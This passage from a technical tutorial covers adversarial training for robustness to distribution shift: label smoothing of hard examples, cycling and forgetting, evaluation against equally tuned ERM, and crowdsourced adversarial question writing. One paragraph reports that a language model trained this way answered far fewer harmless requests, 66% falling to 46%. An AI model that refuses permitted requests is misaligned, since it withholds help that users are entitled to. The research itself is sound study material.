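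A filter based on loss could fail at this. In 10,000 dimensions with unit noise in each, a typical good point lies about 100 units from the true mean. Suppose that 5% of the data are outliers, all 100 units from the true mean in the same direction. Their squared loss is no higher than that of the good points, so the filter can't distinguish them by loss, yet they move the average by 5 units.

It helps to look at the most heavily weighted examples before choosing ε. If they are mostly mislabelled, correcting them is better than discarding a fixed fraction. If they are rare but valid, the adversary is working as intended. A loss that stays high despite a large weight suggests a wrong label, but the learner may just need more training.

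### Softening the labels of hard examples

*Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Lee, Lee et al., 2026) connects hard examples to robust overfitting. The paper defines an example's difficulty by how often the model gets it wrong during training. Perturbations make hard examples disproportionately harder. For example, suppose an example's score is its signed distance from the decision boundary, and an attack reduces the score by 1. With logistic loss, the size of the gradient with respect to the score rises from 0.38 to 0.62 for a score of 0.5, but only from 0.02 to 0.05 for a score of 4.

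Experiments by Lee and colleagues suggest that the learner memorises the hardest examples. After adversarial training on all of CIFAR-10, it resisted attacks on nearly all of the hardest 5,000 training images. When trained without those images, it resisted attacks on almost none of them. Giving the images random labels made little difference to robust test accuracy, so the learner seems to have gained little robustness from their correct labels.

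Removing the hardest 10,000 of the 50,000 images raised robust accuracy from 51.8% to 53.4% and lowered clean accuracy from 87.2% to 84.7%. Removing more than about 20% reduced the benefit. The loss of clean accuracy suggests that many of the removed images were valid and useful, which matters a lot if the aim is to generalise to unusual data rather than to resist small perturbations.

Their alternative, difficulty-proportional label smoothing (DPLS), keeps every image but makes the target less certain for hard ones. If s is an example's difficulty, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the target probability for its recorded label is

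$$1 - (1-\lambda)s$$

where λ is now the target for the hardest example. The rest of the probability is divided equally among the other classes. With ten classes and λ = 0.6, an example of difficulty 0.5 has a target of 0.8 for its label and about 0.02 for each of the others. The learner then gains nothing by becoming completely certain of a label it can only memorise.

The table gives robust accuracy under a strong attack called A³, which can change each pixel by at most 8/255. Pruning removes the hardest 10% of images, and uniform smoothing applies the same average amount of smoothing to every example.

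| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 51.8% | 27.4% | 35.2% | 33.1% |
| Pruning | 52.6% | 28.1% | 40.9% | 33.2% |
| Uniform smoothing | 52.0% | 27.7% | 38.4% | 32.1% |
| DPLS | 54.0% | 29.3% | 42.0% | 34.8% |

DPLS does best on all four, and on the first three it lowers clean accuracy by less than 0.1 points. In a separate comparison on CIFAR-10, DPLS reached 54.0% robust accuracy, against 53.5% for the smoothing approach of Chen and colleagues, but had lower clean accuracy (86.2% against 88.3%). Combining DPLS with parameter averaging raised robust accuracy to 55.9%. The comparison doesn't include early stopping, which Rice and colleagues found hard to beat.

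The SVHN results also show that a weaker attack can overstate a gain in robustness. DPLS appeared to raise accuracy by 24 points, from 52.9% to 76.5%, under an ordinary multi-step attack, but the gain was only 7 points under the stronger A³ attack. The smoothed labels may have made the gradients less useful to the weaker attack without making the network as robust as that test suggested.

### Cycling and forgetting

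Alternating updates can also go round in circles. Suppose that the learner has one parameter w, which is positive if it treats water as a sign of a waterbird and negative if it treats water as a sign of a landbird. The adversary has one parameter a, which is positive if it shows mostly mismatched backgrounds and negative if it shows mostly matching ones. Let the loss be w·a. With step size η, simultaneous updates are

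$$w \leftarrow w - \eta a, \qquad a \leftarrow a + \eta w$$

When the adversary shows mismatched backgrounds, w falls until the learner relies on the opposite shortcut. Matching backgrounds then give the higher loss, so the adversary switches to those and w rises again. The solution is w = 0, where the learner ignores the background, but the updates circle this point without reaching it, and each round multiplies the squared distance from it by 1 + η². At η = 0.1, the distance doubles about every 140 rounds.

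Forgetting is a related problem. Once the learner can handle one kind of example, the adversary stops producing it, and later updates may overwrite that ability. The adversarial loss doesn't show this because it covers only the current examples. A simple check is to save a batch from the adversary at regular intervals and test each new checkpoint on all the saved batches. If the loss on an early batch falls to 0.3 and later climbs to 1.4, the learner has forgotten how to handle some of those examples.

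Several changes to training can help, and they do different things:

- **More adversary updates per learner update** bring training closer to the minimax order. If the adversary fully solves its problem each time and a lies between −1 and 1, the worst-case loss in the example is |w|. The learner can lower this steadily by moving towards zero, provided that its steps become small. The cost is extra computation, and an adversary that is too strong can leave the learner with nothing to learn from, as happened with the one-legged hopper.
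- **An entropy term** keeps the adversary's choices spread out, so old kinds of example don't disappear completely. Dong, Deng and colleagues found that increasing its weight improved robustness up to a point and then reduced it.
- **A KL or similar penalty** pulls a player towards a fixed reference. In the example, adding a pull of strength 0.2 towards zero for both parameters multiplies the squared distance by about 0.97 per round instead of 1.01, so the spiral closes. Here the reference happens to be the solution. In general, a strong penalty moves the end point towards the reference.
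- **Replay of old samples** directly counters forgetting. But old samples may no longer be hard for the current learner. In Dong, Yu and colleagues' tests, a version that used adversarial examples from earlier in training reached 49.2% robust accuracy, barely above the 48.9% for one fresh example per image. Keeping only the search settings and generating new examples reached 50.5%. Replay is therefore best as an addition to new examples.
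- **Mixing in ordinary data** protects average performance, usually at some cost in robustness. In Wang and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10, averaging the ordinary and adversarial losses raised clean accuracy from 84.3% to 87.3% and lowered robust accuracy from 44.4% to 40.1%. Generalist, with one network for each kind of data, reached 89.1% and 46.1%.

A penalty for changing the model's outputs on ordinary data protects only some kinds of behaviour. Hu and colleagues penalise the KL divergence from the original language model on ordinary conversations. With this penalty, Llama-3-8B's score on a general-knowledge benchmark stayed at about 64%, but its score on a test of whether it answers harmless requests fell from 66% to 46%. The penalty's reference data should therefore include examples that resemble the adversary's but call for the ordinary response.

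### Signs, likely causes and first remedies

| Sign | Likely cause | First remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Robust error falls on training data and rises on held-out data | Memorised attacks | Early stopping on held-out robust error, then smoothing or parameter averaging |
| Clean accuracy jumps and accuracy under a multi-step attack drops to near zero | Catastrophic overfitting to a one-step adversary | A multi-step adversary, more noise before the step, or a gradient-alignment penalty |
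| Good results on the training attack and poor results on others | An adversary with too narrow a search or permitted set | More kinds of perturbation, an entropy term, or more varied starting data |
| A few examples keep most of the weight and their loss stays high | Wrong labels or outliers | Manual inspection, then corrected or softened labels |
| Accuracy on a rare group falls after filtering by loss | The filter is discarding valid examples | A smaller discarded fraction, applied within each group |
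| One group keeps nearly all the weight | Group-weight collapse | A KL penalty in the adversary's update |
| Loss rises on saved batches from earlier adversaries | Forgetting | Replay alongside new examples |
| The adversary keeps returning to the same few choices in turn | Cycling | Smaller learner steps, more adversary updates, or a KL penalty |
| Generated images no longer match their labels, or written tasks stop making sense | A reward that pays for invalid examples | A validity check that doesn't depend on the learner |
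| Clean accuracy falls steadily | Too much weight on adversarial data | More ordinary data in each batch |

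## Testing whether generalisation has improved

Training can avoid every fault described in the previous section and still produce a model that does no better than ERM on new data. Checking for improvement requires a test that the method could fail. The shift, the measure and the smallest gain that would justify using the method must all be fixed before training starts. For the bird classifier, adversarial training might replace ERM only if it raises worst-group accuracy at an unfamiliar nature reserve by at least 3 points over an equally tuned ERM model and lowers average accuracy by no more than 1 point.

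### Three kinds of data

| Data | Bird example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out data that the adversary could have produced | New photographs with land or water backgrounds, in any mixture | Checking that training worked |
| Shifted validation data | Photographs from a second reserve | Choosing hyperparameters and checkpoints |
| Unseen test shifts | A third reserve, night photographs, birds on runways | One final comparison |

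A model that improves only on the first kind has adapted to this adversary. If it improves on the first and second kinds but not the third, tuning has probably fitted it to the second reserve.

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of ten datasets with natural shifts, keeps validation and test data apart. Its wildlife photographs come from 323 cameras, and the training, validation and test sets use different cameras. The validation data should also contain no more minority examples than would be available in practice. Delzer and Bender point out that many methods were first shown to work using validation sets with plenty of minority examples, which makes tuning easier than it would be in a hospital with little data.

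Even if nobody used a test shift for tuning, the model's pretraining data may have included similar examples. Yu, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) using OfficeHome, a dataset of everyday objects in four styles. They started from a network pretrained on labelled ImageNet photographs and trained it on three styles at a time. Retraining only the last layer gave 67.9% accuracy on the unseen style, compared with 65.5% for fine-tuning the whole network, so much of the accuracy must have come from pretraining. With a network pretrained without labels, retraining the last layer gave 43.4% and fine-tuning the whole network gave 57.3%. They recommend comparing methods on networks that were pretrained without labels or not pretrained at all. Someone who already plans to use a particular pretrained model can start every method in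 the comparison from that model.

Another useful check is whether the shift causes the low accuracy, because the new data may just be harder. In one WILDS dataset, the task is to find heads of wheat in photographs of fields, which is more difficult where the plants grow densely. A model trained without images from the test regions scored 49.6% on them. When Koh and colleagues replaced some of the training images with images from those regions, the score rose to 63.3%, so better generalisation could plausibly recover about 14 points. They found no similar room for improvement in data on New York police stops, where the task was to predict whether a person was carrying a weapon. Predictions were much worse for some racial groups, but training specifically on those groups didn't help. The data for those groups may be noisier, which worst-case training can't fix.

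### Why tuning on the test shift inflates results

Part of the inflation is luck. Suppose that 20 hyperparameter settings all have a true accuracy of 80% and the test set has 500 photographs. Each measured accuracy then has a standard error of 1.8 points, and if the errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 83.3% on average. The best of five will score about 82.1%, so a method with more tuning looks better by more than a point when there is no difference at all. (The effect is usually smaller in practice, because all the models answer the same 500 photographs and their errors overlap.)

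A larger test set reduces the role of luck, but the test data still reveal which settings suit this particular shift. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) measured this effect on Colored MNIST, where the digit colours are misleading. The methods tested included invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which penalises features whose best final layer differs between training domains. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

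| Hyperparameters chosen on | ERM | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out data from the training domains | 52.0 | 51.8 | 52.0 |
| Data from the test domain | 58.5 | 70.2 | 61.2 |

IRM shows no gain over ERM when both are tuned equally on the training domains, even though IRM in the second row scores 18 points higher than ERM in the first.

The inflation is usually smaller on ordinary photographs. Yu and colleagues found that choosing ERM's hyperparameters separately for each test domain raised average accuracy by 0.07 to 1.26 points, which is still as large as many published improvements. Using the same setting for three test domains removed 35% to 79% of the inflation, which is a good reason to test every model on several shifts.

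Researchers can also design a method around a known test shift. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020) examines VQA-CP, a benchmark of questions about images. Its designers split the data so that answers common for a type of question in training are rare for that type in the test set, and vice versa. Many methods exploited this inversion, and most used the test set to choose models. On some types of question, simple baselines, including one that picked answers at random, beat the best published methods. A fair test measures ordinary and shifted accuracy on the same trained model, so the paper also criticises the habit of retraining a method on a more balanced dataset before measuring its ordinary accuracy.

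### Comparisons that isolate the adversary

If adversarial training does beat ERM on an unseen shift, the gain may still come from something other than the adversary.

| Comparison | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|
| ERM with equal tuning and compute | More hyperparameter trials or longer training |
| The same number of random extra examples | More data, or more varied data |
| A frozen adversary | The adversary's starting point, with no need for it to learn |
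| The same adversary with a different reward | Any trained adversary would have done as well |

A comparison at equal compute should count the compute used by the adversary. If the adversary takes ten gradient steps to alter each batch, one learner update needs about eleven forward and backward passes instead of one. ERM should get the same total compute, to use for longer training, a larger network or more hyperparameter trials. Longer training can make ERM worse, so its checkpoint should also be chosen separately on the shifted validation data. When the method changes the data mixture, the baselines should include simple fixed mixtures, since training on a single domain of the Pile beat a leading selection method.

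The random examples should come from the same source as the adversary's. For a diffusion model, that means generating the same number of images from ordinary prompts and applying the same filter for bad labels. For reweighting, it means assigning the same set of weights to examples at random.

Freezing the adversary before any training shows how much its starting point contributes to the improvement. In PasoDoble, it accounted for at least half. Freezing the adversary after training instead tests whether it needs to keep adapting as the learner changes.

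The last comparison keeps the adversary, its training and its compute, but rewards it for something other than the learner's loss, such as learnability or validity alone. If the learner does as well on the unseen shifts, rewarding the adversary for the learner's failures wasn't necessary. All these runs should share the same seeds and tuning budget, and together they can easily take several times as much compute as the main experiment. If compute is limited, the comparison with random examples is probably the one to keep after ERM, because extra variety is such a common alternative explanation for better generalisation.

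### How equally tuned ERM has compared

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's benchmark, DomainBed, changed how researchers judged progress in this area. It compares nine methods on seven image datasets, each time holding out one domain for testing. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried 20 random hyperparameter settings for each method and test domain, and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in all. With hyperparameters chosen on the training domains, ERM averaged 67.0% accuracy, the best alternative 67.2% and group DRO 65.5%. Most of group DRO's gap to ERM came from one dataset, and on the other six it was 0.4 points behind.

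ERM also beat the best published results on the four datasets they compared. On PACS, for instance, it reached 85.7%, against 84.5% for the best earlier method. They attribute this to a larger network, strong data augmentation and careful tuning, and accept that other methods might improve with the same changes.

The test domains in DomainBed were new, so they lay outside group DRO's uncertainty set. WILDS includes both new domains and changes in the proportions of known groups. The table gives results for five of the ten WILDS datasets, with standard deviations over repeated runs.

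| Dataset and measure | Shift | ERM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments (toxic comments), worst-group accuracy | Known groups, new proportions | 56.0 ± 3.6 | 70.0 ± 2.0 |
| Camelyon17 (tumours), average accuracy | New hospital | 70.3 ± 6.4 | 68.4 ± 7.3 |
| iWildCam (animals), F1 | New cameras | 31.0 ± 1.3 | 23.9 ± 2.1 |
| FMoW (land use), worst-region accuracy | Later years, known regions | 32.3 ± 1.3 | 30.8 ± 0.8 |
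| Amazon (reviews), accuracy at the 10th percentile of users | New reviewers | 53.8 ± 0.8 | 53.3 ± 0.0 |

Group DRO scored below ERM on every dataset except CivilComments, though sometimes by less than the variation between runs. CivilComments is the only one of the ten datasets where the shift is purely a change in group proportions, which is the case group DRO's theory covers. Even there, the adversary may account for only part of the gain. IRM and another method, CORAL, reached about 66% because the code for both also sampled the minority groups more often, much like the balancing methods described earlier.

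A shifted validation set helps only if its shift resembles the one in the test. In WILDS, choosing models on shifted data worked as well as or better than choosing them on data like the training set. In DomainBed, however, holding out each training domain in turn for validation lowered ERM's average accuracy from 67.0% to 63.8%. Nearly all of that drop came from Colored MNIST, where the colour cue differs sharply between a few domains. Without that dataset, the difference is 0.8 points.

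Later studies have mostly found the same pattern. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang et al., 2023) trained more than 10,000 models with 20 methods on 12 datasets and found improvements under some types of subpopulation shift but not others. It also found that choosing models by their accuracy on the worst class worked surprisingly well without group labels.

Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, trained 7,402 networks on data that combine modalities such as video and sound. Gains over ERM were mostly small, except in diagnosing motor faults, where the best method reached 78.2% and ERM 69.9%. No method won consistently. The method that did best on one set of kitchen videos, for example, came last on motor faults, below ERM. In *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition*, a September 2026 study, no alternative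 objective significantly beat ERM, and several did significantly worse in one of the study's two settings.

Most methods in these later studies don't use an adversary to choose data, so the results are better evidence about how well ERM performs than about adversarial training. They also give no reason to expect the best method on one shift to be the best on another.

### Questions written to fool a model

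People can also act as the adversary. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) tested whether this helps. Their test was unusually clean because they assigned writers to groups at random. Of the 984 crowdworkers who took part, 741 wrote questions about short Wikipedia passages and marked the answers in the text. One group tried to fool a BERT model, another tried to fool an ELECTRA model, and a third wrote questions without seeing a model. All three had the same pool of passages, nearly the same instructions and the same base pay of $0.75 for five questions. Writers in the first two groups earned another $0.15 for every question the model got wrong, so they could double their pay.

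The study took seven months, cost about $50,000 and produced more than 150,000 questions. For each passage on which someone had fooled the model, Kaushik and colleagues counted the successful questions and built three training sets with that number of questions per passage:

- the questions that fooled the model
- a random choice from the questions written to fool it, whether or not they succeeded
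- a random choice from the standard questions.

Comparing the first set with the second measures the effect of keeping only the successes, and comparing the second with the third measures the effect of the incentive. The three sets based on BERT each had about 11,300 training questions. The study trained several models on each set, ten times each, and tested them on three adversarial datasets from earlier work and 12 other datasets, including biomedical, news and textbook questions. The table shows the average percentage of answers that exactly matched the reference.

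| Training questions | BERT, adversarial tests | BERT, other tests | RoBERTa, adversarial tests | RoBERTa, other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fooled the model | 16.9 | 23.4 | 32.8 | 38.0 |
| Written to fool it, random choice | 19.5 | 30.2 | 33.5 | 42.6 |
| Standard | 17.7 | 33.2 | 24.3 | 43.9 |

When trained on adversarial questions instead of standard ones, BERT gained little or nothing on the adversarial tests and did significantly worse on 9 of the 12 other datasets. RoBERTa, a stronger model that the question writers had not written their questions against, gained about 9 points on the adversarial tests but lost between 1 and 6 points on the other datasets.

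DROP, one of the 12 datasets, is an exception to the average results. It requires reasoning about numbers, and its creators also collected it adversarially. RoBERTa scored 38.1% on DROP after training on the randomly chosen adversarial questions and 24.4% after training on standard ones. Excluding DROP increases the average advantage of standard questions from 1.3 to 2.6 points.

One possible explanation is that the writers found what BERT was bad at and wrote more of it, so the training data contained less of everything else. In the validation sets of 1,130 questions each, 148 of the standard questions began with "when", compared with 50 of those that fooled BERT. Questions about numbers were more common among the adversarial ones. Keeping only the questions that fooled BERT made this imbalance worse. It may also have kept more wrong answers, since other workers checked only about a fifth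 of the questions.

Mixing the new questions with 23,100 ordinary ones reduced the advantage of standard questions over randomly chosen adversarial ones on the 12 datasets, from 3.0 to 1.8 points for BERT and from 1.3 to 0.7 points for RoBERTa.

### Twenty rounds of adversarial writing

Kaushik and colleagues collected one round of questions against fixed models. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, ran 20 rounds. Their workers read one of ten paragraphs and wrote sentences that either followed from it or didn't. One group saw no model, one tried to fool a fixed model, and one tried to fool a model that trained on the new sentences after every round. Each group wrote 11,000 sentences, of which about 7,000 were kept after several other workers agreed on the label.

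The main test set had about 980 sentences on the same ten paragraphs. Researchers wrote them without a model, so the set wasn't built to favour the adversarial data. For the first four rounds, training on standard data gave the best results. After 20 rounds, training on sentences written against the updated model gave 84.4% accuracy, with 26% fewer errors than training on standard data. Training on sentences written against the fixed model gave results between these two. Both improvements over standard data were statistically significant.

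The gain also appeared in a different network, ALBERT, which no writer had tried to fool. Its accuracy was 83.1% with standard data, 84.6% with data written to fool the fixed model, and 85.8% with data written to fool the updated model. Each adversarial sentence cost about twice as much as a standard one, but accuracy with standard data had levelled off early, so buying more standard data would have helped little.

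The two studies seem to contradict each other because they measured different things. Wallace and colleagues' main test used new sentences about familiar paragraphs. On two datasets with other texts, all three models performed about as well as the model they had started from. Neither study therefore found that adversarial writing improved performance on unfamiliar, non-adversarial data in general.

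Wallace and colleagues also had far more data per text, with about 700 sentences on each paragraph, compared with about three questions on each passage for Kaushik and colleagues. If writers ask only three questions about a passage and concentrate on one weakness, they leave most of the material uncovered. When they write 700 sentences and the model's old weaknesses keep getting fixed, they have to look for new ones. This explanation fits the longer study, where adversarial data took the lead late and had more varied sentences.

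The question-answering models got worse on other datasets, but Wallace and colleagues' models didn't. One likely reason is that Wallace and colleagues' models had already trained on three large standard datasets, which may have protected them as the 23,100 ordinary questions partly protected the question-answering models. The tasks and label checks also differed, so the two studies alone can't establish the reason.

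### Choosing between average and worst-group accuracy

Even a well-run comparison often ends with one method ahead on average and the other ahead on the worst group. The choice then depends on the expected shift. Yang and colleagues describe the trade-off between worst-group accuracy and other important measures as fundamental. In the following invented example, two methods, each trained with five seeds, classify 20,000 test photographs, of which 1,000 (5%) belong to the worst group.

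| Seed | ERM, average | Adversarial, average | ERM, worst group | Adversarial, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.1 | 91.8 | 72 | 83 |
| 2 | 94.4 | 92.5 | 76 | 80 |
| 3 | 93.9 | 91.6 | 69 | 85 |
| 4 | 94.3 | 92.3 | 74 | 78 |
| 5 | 94.3 | 91.8 | 74 | 84 |
| Mean | 94.2 | 92.0 | 73 | 82 |

The adversarial method loses 2.2 points on average (95% interval about 1.7 to 2.7) and gains 9 points on the worst group (95% interval about 5 to 13). These intervals cover only the variation between training runs. The worst-group result also depends on which 1,000 photographs were sampled, and running more seeds does not measure that variation. Including it widens the worst-group interval to roughly 4 to 14 points.

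Outside the worst group, ERM is right 95.3% of the time and the adversarial method 92.5%, a difference of 2.8 points. If the worst group makes up a share s of the new data, the adversarial method has the higher average accuracy when

$$9s > 2.8(1-s)$$

which means when s is above about 24%. With a worst-group gain of 14 points the threshold would be 17%, and with a gain of 4 points it would be 41%.

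If the classifier is used at a reserve where the group's share rises from 5% to 10%, ERM is the better choice, with an expected accuracy of 93.1% against 91.5% for the adversarial method. At a reserve where the group makes up half of the photographs, the adversarial method is better, with 87.3% against 84.2%. For a share between 17% and 41%, the results don't show which method is better, and more test photographs from the worst group would help more than a sixth seed.

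This calculation gives every mistake equal weight. A mistake in the group may matter more if the group contains a protected species, and at the first reserve the adversarial method becomes the better choice once such a mistake counts about 2.8 times as much as any other. The calculation also assumes that accuracy within each group stays the same, so it can't be used for night photographs or birds on runways, where both methods need a direct test.
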